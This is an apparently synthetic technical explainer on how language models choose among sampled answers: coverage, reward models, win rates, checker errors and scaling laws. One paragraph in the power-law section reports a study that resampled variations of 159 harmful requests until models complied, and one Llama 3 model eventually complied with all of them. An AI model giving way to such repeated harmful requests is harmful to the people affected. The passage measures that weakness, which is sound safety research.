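# How language models choose from a finite set of sampled answers

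## Drawing a set of answers and choosing one

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. For every prompt (the text a user gives it), the model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could write, and the answer the user sees is one draw from that distribution. A second draw may differ in wording, reasoning or conclusion, so the same model can solve a mathematics problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

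Because sampling another answer takes only computing time, developers often sample several and keep one. A programmer may run ten drafts of a function against a set of tests and keep one that passes. A company may have a second model score several chat replies and show the user the best one. Groups of people have also voted among statements that a model drafted for them. In each case, the *generator* is the model together with its sampling settings, the *candidate set* is the N answers it produces for one prompt, and the *selector* is the program or people that pick one. N is seldom more than a thousand, and even a one-paragraph reply can take more forms than anyone could list, so the selector chooses from a tiny sample of what the generator might have written.

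### How the settings shape the draws

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule turns those scores into a choice. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, split that rule into two steps: first fix a probability for each token, then pick a token by those probabilities. The usual formula for the first step has one adjustable number, the temperature τ:

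q(v) = exp(s(v)/τ) / Σ exp(s(u)/τ)

Here s(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Ji and colleagues use a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the formula gives them probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. At temperature 0.5 the probability of a rises (87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%), and at temperature 2 the probabilities are closer together (54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2%). As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to a. Always taking the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding, and it is useless for building a candidate set because N runs produce N copies of the same answer.

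Top-k and top-p sampling remove the unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k highest-scoring tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2 and temperature 1, the toy example becomes 73.1% for a and 26.9% for b. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 90% it would again keep a and b, which together hold about 96%. In the flatter distribution at temperature 2, those two hold only 87.8%, so the same threshold would keep c as well. Both methods remove a long tail of tokens that mostly lead to nonsense, but an answer that needs one of those tokens now has probability zero, and no number of draws will produce it.

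These settings can affect accuracy considerably. Ji and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, at the high temperature of 0.9. Plain sampling reached 53.0% accuracy and top-k 56.2%. Their own decoding rule, designed to spread probability over several good alternatives, reached 71.6%. Across their tests of two models from one family on three benchmarks, the gains were largest at high temperatures, where plain sampling is least reliable, so this result is better evidence of how badly plain sampling can do than of the usual benefit. Training can also narrow the range of a model's answers.

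Everything below assumes that the N draws are independent, meaning that each is generated from the prompt without regard to the others. Beam search, an older way of getting several answers from one model, instead keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each by every possible token, and retains the extensions with the highest total probability. Suppose that the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that the most likely next token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a pair of tokens whose probability is 0.30. Beam search with two partial answers keeps both A and B, so it finds the pair that starts with B, whose probability is 0.36. Beam search is deterministic and its final answers often share most of their words, so a beam of sixteen may hold far less variety than sixteen independent draws.

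### Selectors and the scores behind them

Some selectors can establish that an answer is right, by running a program against tests or verifying a proof line by line. Most questions allow no such check, so the selector must rely on opinion or agreement. It may be a vote among the samples, a learned score, a second language model acting as judge (an LLM judge), or a panel of people. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) list human annotators, reward models and LLM judges as the choosers developers use to build training data from sampled answers.

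A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for better answers. It is usually a language model that developers have trained further on human judgements. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that adjusts the generator so that its answers earn higher scores. The scores can also be used to choose among finished answers without changing the generator. This is called best-of-N sampling, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes it in three steps: generate N responses independently, score each with the reward model, and return the one with the highest score. The choice can also be random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) picks candidate i with a probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is its score and λ is a temperature, as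 in the token formula. A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large λ makes all candidates equally likely, which is equivalent to drawing a single answer from the generator.

Developers need human judgements to train a reward model, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one consistently. The Bradley–Terry model links these comparisons to scores by assuming that answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an answer's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. A pair contributes a loss of only 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points, but 2.13 if it trails by two. Pukdee and colleagues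 note that the comparisons fix the scores only up to an added constant, because the loss depends only on differences. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that raw scores are not comparable across prompts, so a 3 on one question need not be better than a 1 on another. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, remark that it is far from obvious when human preferences follow the logistic curve.

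For this reason, many researchers report a win rate instead of an average score. The win rate of one source of answers against another is the probability that an answer from the first beats an answer from the second on the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. Two equally good sources each have a win rate of 50%. Gui and colleagues argue for this measure because preferences show only how answers rank, not how far apart they are in quality. Any change to the scores that preserves their order fits the same preferences equally well. Such a change can alter which of two models has the higher average score, but it doesn't affect win rates.

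### A good candidate must exist, and the selector must pick it

Suppose that an answer is either correct or incorrect, and that a single draw is correct with probability p. All N independent draws are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one is right, the coverage, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each answer a model samples has a 2% chance of being correct (p = 0.02), a set of 100 independent samples contains at least one correct answer about 87% of the time. This probability is the coverage for that problem. Coverage averaged over a collection of problems is called pass@N, where N is the number of samples per problem, so pass@1 is ordinary single-answer accuracy.

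Coverage has to be calculated for each problem and then averaged, because applying the formula to the average p can overstate it. If half the problems in a test have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0, the average p is 0.02. The formula gives 87% coverage for that average after a hundred draws, but the draws would cover 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) defines coverage this way, as an expectation over problems, and it separates two reasons why a set may lack a good answer. One is finite-sample error, where a useful answer has some probability but isn't drawn. The other is a blind spot, where its probability is zero. More draws reduce finite-sample error, but neither more draws nor a better selector can fix a blind spot.

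Coverage is the success rate a perfect selector would achieve. The actual success rate is coverage multiplied by the probability that the selector picks a correct candidate when the set contains one. Zhao and Ren (2026) distinguish the two as candidate coverage and delivered-answer accuracy in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. If coverage is 87% and the selector picks a correct answer from 60% of the sets that contain one, users receive a correct answer about 52% of the time.

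That 60% is itself an average over very different situations, since one correct answer among a hundred is harder to find than forty. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives the exact sum:

S = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k) · A(k), for k from 0 to N

The part before A(k) is the binomial probability that exactly k of the N draws are correct, and A(k) is the probability that the selector then returns one of those k. If the selector always returns a correct answer when there is one, A(k) = 1 for every k above zero, and the sum reduces to the coverage formula. If it picks at random, A(k) = k/N and the sum is exactly p, so the extra draws do not improve accuracy. Useful selectors fall between p and coverage, while a selector that favours wrong answers falls below p.

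When N is large, the number of correct candidates is usually close to its expected value, Np, so success depends mostly on how well the selector chooses from that typical mixture. For p = 0.02 and N = 1,000, the mixture is about 20 correct answers and 980 wrong ones, and best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among the 20 exceeds the highest among the 980. Drawing more answers adds to both groups. Coverage can only rise with N, but delivered accuracy can fall, because a larger set of wrong answers is more likely to include one that the selector badly overrates. Researchers call the general form of this failure overoptimisation.

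Measurements show that real selectors fail on some problems for which a correct answer was sampled. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) compares coverage with majority-vote accuracy for three Qwen models on five benchmarks, using two versions of its sampling method. Coverage was higher in every case, by at least 1.5 percentage points and a median of 4.2. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the highest coverage of any model was 22.2%, so nearly four in five problems had no correct candidate and no selector could have solved them. The method duplicates some partial answers and drops others, so the samples are not independent. The comparison between coverage and voting still holds, but the formula above does not apply to these numbers.

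*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* uses the same comparison to calculate oracle-gap recovery, which is the system's gain over pass@1 divided by the gain a perfect selector would have made on the same candidates. A model with 20% pass@1, 60% coverage and 50% accuracy after selection has recovered 30 of a possible 40 points, or 75%. If the coverage gap is large and recovery is low, the selector is the weak part. If recovery is high, further progress has to come from drawing better answers or more of them.

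### No answer becomes more than N times as likely

Coverage limits how often any selector can return a correct answer. A similar limit holds for each individual answer, and it requires no notion of correctness. Let p(y) be the probability that the generator writes the answer y in one draw, and q(y) the probability that the whole procedure, drawing and choosing together, returns y. The procedure can return y only if at least one of the N draws was y. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. There are N draws, and each equals y with probability p(y), so

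q(y) ≤ N · p(y)

Vijayavallabh (2026) gives this proof in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* and points out that it assumes little about the selector, which may read the answers, use scores, take a vote, choose at random or ignore the candidates entirely. The same inequality holds for any class of answers, such as all answers that contain a particular sentence.

The bound is too loose to be useful for common answers. With p = 0.02 and N = 100, it gives an upper limit of 2 on the probability, while the coverage formula gives 87%. For rare answers, the two limits are nearly equal. If the generator writes an answer once in a million draws, a best-of-100 procedure can return it at most once in ten thousand runs. Returning it half the time would take at least half a million draws per run, however good the selector. Selection can make occasional answers more frequent, but it needs a very large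 number of draws to produce answers that the generator almost never writes.

The bound also limits how much selection can increase the chance of reproducing protected text. Vijayavallabh considers a model that has never seen a set of protected books and asks how likely it is to reproduce 50 particular tokens from one of them. For the median of 758 test passages, the probability in a single response was about 10^−69. Choosing one of 64 draws raises it to at most about 10^−67.6, even if the selector has the full text of the book and picks any draw that reproduces the passage. The guarantee may be much weaker for a model trained on the open web, which satisfies the same inequality but may start with high probabilities for famous passages. The allowed increase also multiplies with each round of selection. If a selector chooses among N continuations for each of B successive blocks of text, the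 factor for the whole answer is N^B, and a user who queries the system repeatedly builds up a similar product.

The bound applies to the probability of a whole answer, not to the probability of the rest of an answer given its beginning. An earlier draft of Vijayavallabh's paper contained an error on this point, which a reviewer noticed. Suppose the generator writes two digits, nearly always 00, but 10 once in a million times and 11 once in a billion. If we draw two answers and the selector ranks 11 above 00 and 00 above 10, it returns 10 only when both draws are 10, about once in a trillion cases. It returns 11 whenever either draw is 11, about twice in a billion. No answer has become more than twice as likely, but among returned answers that begin with 1, the second digit is 1 in 99.95% of cases, compared with 0.1% in the generator's own output.

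### What best-of-N does to the distribution

The distribution that best-of-N produces is simple to derive if no two answers tie and each answer is improbable enough that repeats don't matter. An answer's rank u is the share of the generator's output that scores lower, so the rank of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A draw with rank u is chosen if the other N − 1 draws all rank below it, which has probability u^(N−1). By symmetry, the same is true for each of the N draws, so best-of-N multiplies the density of answers at rank u by N · u^(N−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives this result by the same symmetry. The factor reaches N only at the top rank, consistent with the general bound. For N = 16, it is 1 at a rank of about 0.83 and roughly 1/2,000 at the median, so best-of-16 makes the top 17% of answers more common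 and all others rarer.

Best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N + 1) against a fresh draw. Suppose we make N + 1 draws and set one aside at random as the opponent. The best of the remaining N loses only if the opponent is the best of all N + 1. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so this happens with probability 1/(N + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe best-of-N as having "n-to-1 chances of winning".

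How far has the distribution moved in exchange? The usual measure is the KL divergence. For each answer that the new procedure returns, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, then average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a divergence of zero means that nothing has changed. Here the ratio is N · u^(N−1), and the average of log u for the winning answer is −1/N. The divergence is therefore log N + (N − 1)(−1/N), or

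KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the win rate is 94% and the divergence is 1.84 nats. The table lists these quantities alongside coverage for a question where one draw in fifty is correct.

| N | Coverage at p = 0.02 | Win rate against a fresh draw | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 27.6% | 94.1% | 1.84 |
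| 64 | 72.6% | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 4.55 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for several years, is only an upper bound and that the true value can be far below it. Their simplest case is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N returns the better output almost every time. The divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate levels off at 75%, because half of all comparisons are ties. Much the same happens with a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", because the model gives nearly the same reply each time. The formula is accurate when the N draws are unlikely to contain repeats, as is usually true of long, open-ended answers.

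Gui and colleagues found that, under the no-ties assumption, the best possible way of reweighting the generator's answers beats best-of-N by less than one percentage point in win rate at the same divergence. The gap is widest at N = 2. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, however, gives a three-answer example in which best-of-N stays well short of the best attainable trade-off until N is around 50. The two results are compatible because Gui and colleagues measure win rate over a practically continuous range of answers, whereas the example measures average score, and nearly all of that score is concentrated on one answer with a 5% probability. Someone who trusts the order of the scores but not their size has good reason to rely on the first result. Gui and colleagues also found large differences in answer length that their KL estimates did not reflect, so divergence is only a rough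 measure of how much the text has changed.

The 94% is the rate at which the winner beats a fresh draw by the selector's own score. It follows from counting alone, so it doesn't measure quality. A reward model that assigned scores at random would produce the same 94%, and readers would notice no improvement in the answers.

### Why the gains flatten

An extra draw helps only if it improves on the earlier ones. For coverage, draw N + 1 matters only when the first N have all failed, so it adds p(1 − p)^N. At p = 0.02, the first draw adds two percentage points and the 101st adds about a quarter of a point. In best-of-N, the extra draw has to beat the best so far, and the expected gain in win rate is 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)). The second draw adds 16.7 points and the seventeenth adds a third of a point. For large N, each doubling still adds about 0.69 nats to the KL formula, so past the first few dozen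 draws the distribution of chosen answers keeps moving away from the generator's at the same rate per doubling, while the win rate rises by less each time.

These are averages, and a particular set may do better or worse. If the best candidate so far has rank u, one more draw beats it with probability 1 − u and then improves the rank by (1 − u)/2 on average, for an expected gain of (1 − u)²/2. That is 12.5 points when the best candidate is at the median and less than 0.2 points when it beats 94% of fresh draws. Jacobson and colleagues base a stopping rule on this kind of calculation. Their system generates a first batch, estimates the rank of its best answer, and requests a second batch only if the expected improvement outweighs the predicted cost, including the user's waiting time. In simulations it matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N at a lower combined cost. Its savings over rules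 that ignore waiting time were largest when response times varied widely and the first batch's delay predicted the second's well.

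## Code and mathematics answers picked by a checker

Choosing among answers is easiest when a computer can test each one, as it can with programs and formal proofs. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated sampling can improve results on such tasks.

"Large Language Monkeys" used five sets of problems: 128 school-level word problems (GSM8K), 128 harder mathematics problems (MATH), 130 problems stated in Lean, competitive programming tasks (CodeContests), and real issues reported against open-source software (SWE-bench Lite). Lean is a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. On the first four sets, the paper drew 10,000 independent answers per problem from each of two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each attempt at a software issue is a long exchange between a model and its editing tools, so for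 that set it used only DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 attempts per issue.

### Coverage in ten thousand attempts

A single set of N draws gives a noisy estimate of coverage, because each problem counts as simply solved or unsolved. Brown and colleagues therefore used an estimator that draws on all the samples at once. If a model has written M answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for a set of N is

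pass@N = 1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N answers from M, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of N that contain no correct answer. Most papers write k instead of N, so this is usually called the pass@k estimator. With ten samples of which two are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no correct answer, and the estimate is 53.3%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the coverage formula would give 48.8%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The estimator is unbiased because any N of the M samples are N independent draws, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. It can only be used for N up to M, and it gives zero for every such N if no sample is correct.

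On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, or 126 of the 128 problems. On the software issues, DeepSeek's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Several attempts could also cost less than a single attempt by a better model. Five DeepSeek attempts at every issue cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt at each by GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%. But eight Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because their training data held less code.

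Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often followed the curve c ≈ exp(a · N^b), where N is the number of draws and a and b are both negative. The logarithm of coverage therefore follows a power law in N. When coverage is high, −log c nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so that share also falls as a power of N. On MATH, the unsolved share fell from 17.1% to 1.6%, about elevenfold, when the number of draws rose a hundredfold. The curve fit the data less closely than the well-known laws relating a model's performance to its training compute, and it fit worst on the Lean problems.

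### Where the power law comes from

If each draw solves a given problem with probability p, the chance that all N draws fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks by the same factor with every draw and so falls much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that individual problems behave this way and attributed the slower, power-law fall in the average failure rate to differences in difficulty between problems.

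Suppose that p, the chance that one draw solves a problem, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)^N is then 1/(N + 1), so ten draws leave 9.1% of problems unsolved, a hundred leave 1.0% and a thousand leave 0.1%. If every problem instead had p = 0.5, the same average, ten draws would leave 0.1% unsolved and a hundred practically none. Easy problems tend to be solved early, so after N draws most of the unsolved ones have a p below about 1/N. In this example, 1/N of all problems are that hard.

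More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls in proportion to N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the converse holds, so a power law in the average requires a density of this shape near zero. The uniform example has b = 1. With b = 0.5, more of the problems are very hard, and the number of draws must quadruple to halve the unsolved share.

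Their account also explains why one model didn't follow the power law. Researchers had sampled many variations of 159 harmful requests to see how often a model would comply with at least one variation of each. The average compliance rate followed a power law for most models, but it rose faster for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. That model had complied with every request within the sampling budget, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the rise.

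The unsolved share stops following a power law if some problems are blind spots, where p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is exactly zero. If 5% of the problems are blind spots, the unsolved share levels off at 5%, and a fitted power law that predicts full coverage is too optimistic. Ten thousand failed samples on a problem are too few to tell whether its p is zero or one in a million.

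Assuming that all problems are equally hard leads to large errors in predicted coverage, even with few draws. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the samples that Brown and colleagues released, along with several other public collections. The smaller Llama model solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten draws if all problems were equally hard. Measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

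### Tests that pass wrong programs

A selector would need the answer key to turn 98.4% coverage on MATH into 98.4% accuracy. Brown and colleagues tried three selectors that don't need one: a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest gain in accuracy for any of them between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the gap between coverage and accuracy. The researchers read 105 chains of reasoning that led the smaller Llama model to correct GSM8K answers and judged more than 90% of them sound. They did not check the reasoning of the much smaller Pythia-160M, whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%, and correct answers reached by bad reasoning may account for much of that rise.

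Automatic tests for code can also be wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests, sometimes because several outputs were valid but the tests accepted only one. Brown and colleagues also used the same tests to choose answers and to grade them, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success.

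Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the original tests from two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, to select programs. They then used much larger test suites to grade the programs that passed. For a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list, one model's program also cut off the decimals, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted number words correctly but lost any duplicates.

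With unlimited attempts, a model whose programs are checked by such tests will produce one that passes on nearly every task. Its accuracy is then the probability that a passing program is correct, and further sampling cannot raise it. Stroebl and colleagues found that this limit was lower for weaker models. For several, it was below the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o with any number of samples. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of passing programs were wrong.

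If shipping a bug does harm, the best number of attempts may be very small even when computing is free. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and 87% of the programs written for them are correct. The other 42% are hard, and only 13% of their programs are correct. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the chance of accepting a correct program is 56% and the chance of accepting a wrong one is 11%. If the tests reject the first two programs, the task is almost certainly hard, and the third attempt has a 15% chance of yielding an accepted correct program and a 21% chance of yielding an accepted wrong one. If a bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. In the measured data, when a bug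 was counted as doing four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four language models compared. When bugs were counted as less harmful, the best number varied widely between model families, and the researchers could not explain why.

### The ceiling that false acceptances set

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, includes a formula that accounts for both the number of sampled answers and the checker's errors. For a single problem, let p be the probability that a sampled answer is correct, τ the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The selector returns a random accepted answer. If there are none, it returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

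A draw is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is accepted, whether right or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The chance that the checker accepts at least one of N independent draws is 1 − (1 − s)^N, by the same reasoning as for coverage. An accepted answer is correct with probability a/s, and since the selector picks among accepted answers at random, this is also the probability that its pick is correct. Multiplying the two gives

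success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

If p = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, then a = 0.09, s = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135, and a/s is two thirds. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the success rate approaches 67%. The table compares this checker with a stricter one that accepts only 1% of wrong answers.

| N | Coverage | Success, f = 0.05 | Success, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
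| 3 | 27.1% | 23.5% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 51.0% | 58.9% |
| 30 | 95.8% | 65.8% | 86.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 66.7% | 90.9% |

The choice of checker makes little difference with three draws but a 24-point difference with a hundred. The ceiling is also much lower on hard problems, where large candidate sets are most useful. At p = 0.01, the checker with f = 0.05 has a ceiling of 15%, because it accepts more than five wrong answers for every correct one.

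False rejections do less damage. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any τ above zero, and a low τ only increases the number of draws needed. If f is above zero, a lower τ also lowers the ceiling, because the checker accepts fewer of the correct answers but just as many of the wrong ones.

Stronger models need better checkers in one respect, because their mistakes can be harder to catch. Using the samples from Stroebl and colleagues' study, Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models hit lower limits, because those limits also depend on how many wrong programs a model writes. Suppose that a weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong ones pass, while a strong model is correct 85% of the time and 31%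 of its wrong ones pass. If all correct programs pass, wrong programs make up 12% of what the tests accept from the weak model and only 5% from the strong one.

Developers can adapt a score-based checker to a new generator by resetting its threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 still passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as expected by chance. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to reset, so developers who switch generators need to measure the suite's error rates again.

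### Models and judges that fail together

Adding a second model helps only if it does better on the problems that the first one misses, and models tend to fail on the same problems. Across the 128 MATH problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80, and each solves the same 38 problems less than 5% of the time. The best mixture of the two would add five points to the success rate if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Similarly, there were 26 software issues, out of 500 attempted by 175 AI systems, that none of the systems solved.

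Checkers can share errors as well. Iyengar examined eight LLM judges that had marked answers to MATH500 problems as right or wrong. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got approval from at least six judges. Asking more judges about one of these answers mostly adds approvals.

Suppose that a developer asks k judges about each answer and goes by the majority. Write T_k for the probability that the majority accepts a correct answer and F_k for the probability that it accepts a wrong one. With many draws, success approaches

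ceiling = p · T_k / (p · T_k + (1 − p) · F_k)

Replacing one judge with a majority vote of k judges lowers this ceiling exactly when the vote multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones (F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1).

An example from the study shows how that can happen. Each judgement has a 0.75 probability of accepting any given answer in a group that makes up 60% of the wrong answers, and a 0.05 probability for the other 40%, so a single judgement accepts a wrong answer 47% of the time. A very large panel accepts all of the first group and none of the second, which raises the rate to 60%. If judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and always reject the other 10%, the panel accepts the same correct answers as a single judge, and at p = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if each judgement accepts any given correct answer with probability 0.6, the panel raises true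 acceptances from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the additional wrong answers accepted.

On MATH500, going from one judgement to nine increased acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct ones by 2.6%, so the condition held for the answers taken together. Success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, depending on N, so the main harm was wasted computing. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine judgements reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. Extra judgements can therefore help on some kinds of question but not others, and a developer needs labelled examples to find out which.

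### Dividing a fixed budget

SPLIT uses the formula to choose how many answers to draw, from which models, and how much checking to do. It first uses a pilot set of problems with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 samples each, to estimate how difficulty varies, how strongly the models' failures are correlated, and how often the checker errs. It then computes the expected success of every option within the budget and picks the best. Iyengar calibrated the method on half of the problems in each collection and compared its choices on the other half with the best choice in hindsight.

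Some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of that best choice in every setting, while each of the simple rules fell short by at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using nine judges fell short by 1.7 points on MATH500 and 3.8 on GPQA, and never using more than one fell short by 0.1 points on MATH500 and 2.6 on GPQA. When only one attempt was available for each software issue, requiring a judge's approval reduced the share resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct fixes that had no replacement.

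SPLIT's advantage over always using the strongest model is less impressive than it looks. That rule lost 12 points on MATH, mainly because the smallest budgets could not pay for even one of the model's answers, so it returned nothing. Few developers would follow the rule that literally. On CodeContests with real tests, SPLIT beat it by only 0.32 points, which is within chance, and lost to it by about half a point when all models had the same price per token. On the software issues, a version of SPLIT that ignored how the judge's accuracy varies between tasks did 2.4 points worse than the best choice.

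According to the formula, once the checker has accepted one answer to a problem, the probability of success is a/s, and accepting more answers does not change it. In simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first acceptance used 5 to 25% less computing for about the same success rate. Using the saved computing on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

Iyengar also tested how well SPLIT predicts success with many more draws than the pilot contained. The comparison was a fitted power law, which keeps rising even after the checker has begun to limit success. With a simulated checker, the average error was 7.6 points for the power law and 1.9 for SPLIT, but that checker made its errors in much the way SPLIT's formula assumes. With real tests on CodeContests, the error was 2.8 points for the power law and 2.1 for SPLIT. SPLIT was less accurate than the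 power law on pure coverage (3.3 points against 2.6) and clearly less accurate when the selector took the highest-scoring attempt at a software issue (3.3 against 1.6). In that last case, success depends on how accurate the very highest scores are, and a small pilot contains few of them.

A method can rank options well and still forecast badly, because an error that affects all options equally does not change their order. The evidence for SPLIT's choices is therefore stronger than the evidence for its predictions. Both come from a single-author preprint. The formula also treats a problem's candidates as independent, so near-duplicates could make it inaccurate.

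### Open problems with a strict checker

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) covers a case where false acceptances are close to zero but correct answers are extremely rare. AI systems had to prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A separate program checked whether each proof was valid, used no extra assumptions, and addressed exactly the stated conjecture.

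In the formula, f is almost zero, so nearly every accepted proof is correct and success is limited by how often a system produces one. Errors can still come from bugs in the checking software or from conjectures that someone has translated wrongly into Lean. The strict check also makes τ low, because a system may find a sound argument and fail to formalise it. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives the example of an earlier AI result on another Erdős problem, where an 18-page written proof took 1.2 million lines of code in Lean.

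Five models each made one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. The researchers then made further attempts with the same model, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solution.

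| Erdős problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The difference in cost per solution is only a rough guide to the value of extra attempts, because budgets and settings varied and some of the money was spent solving the same conjectures again. The researchers also corrected the fixed-budget score. They had metered the model at an older model's rates because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. They recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that came in under $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1.

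Difficulty varied even more across these conjectures than across the MATH samples. Every attempt succeeded on two conjectures, while Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 attempts on 56 others and all of them failed. Three failures on a single conjecture are weak evidence, since a model with a 20% chance per attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time. The 172 failures together are stronger evidence, because if each attempt had even a 2% chance of success, all of them would fail only about 3% of the time. For most of these conjectures, a few more attempts with the same model and budget would probably have failed too.

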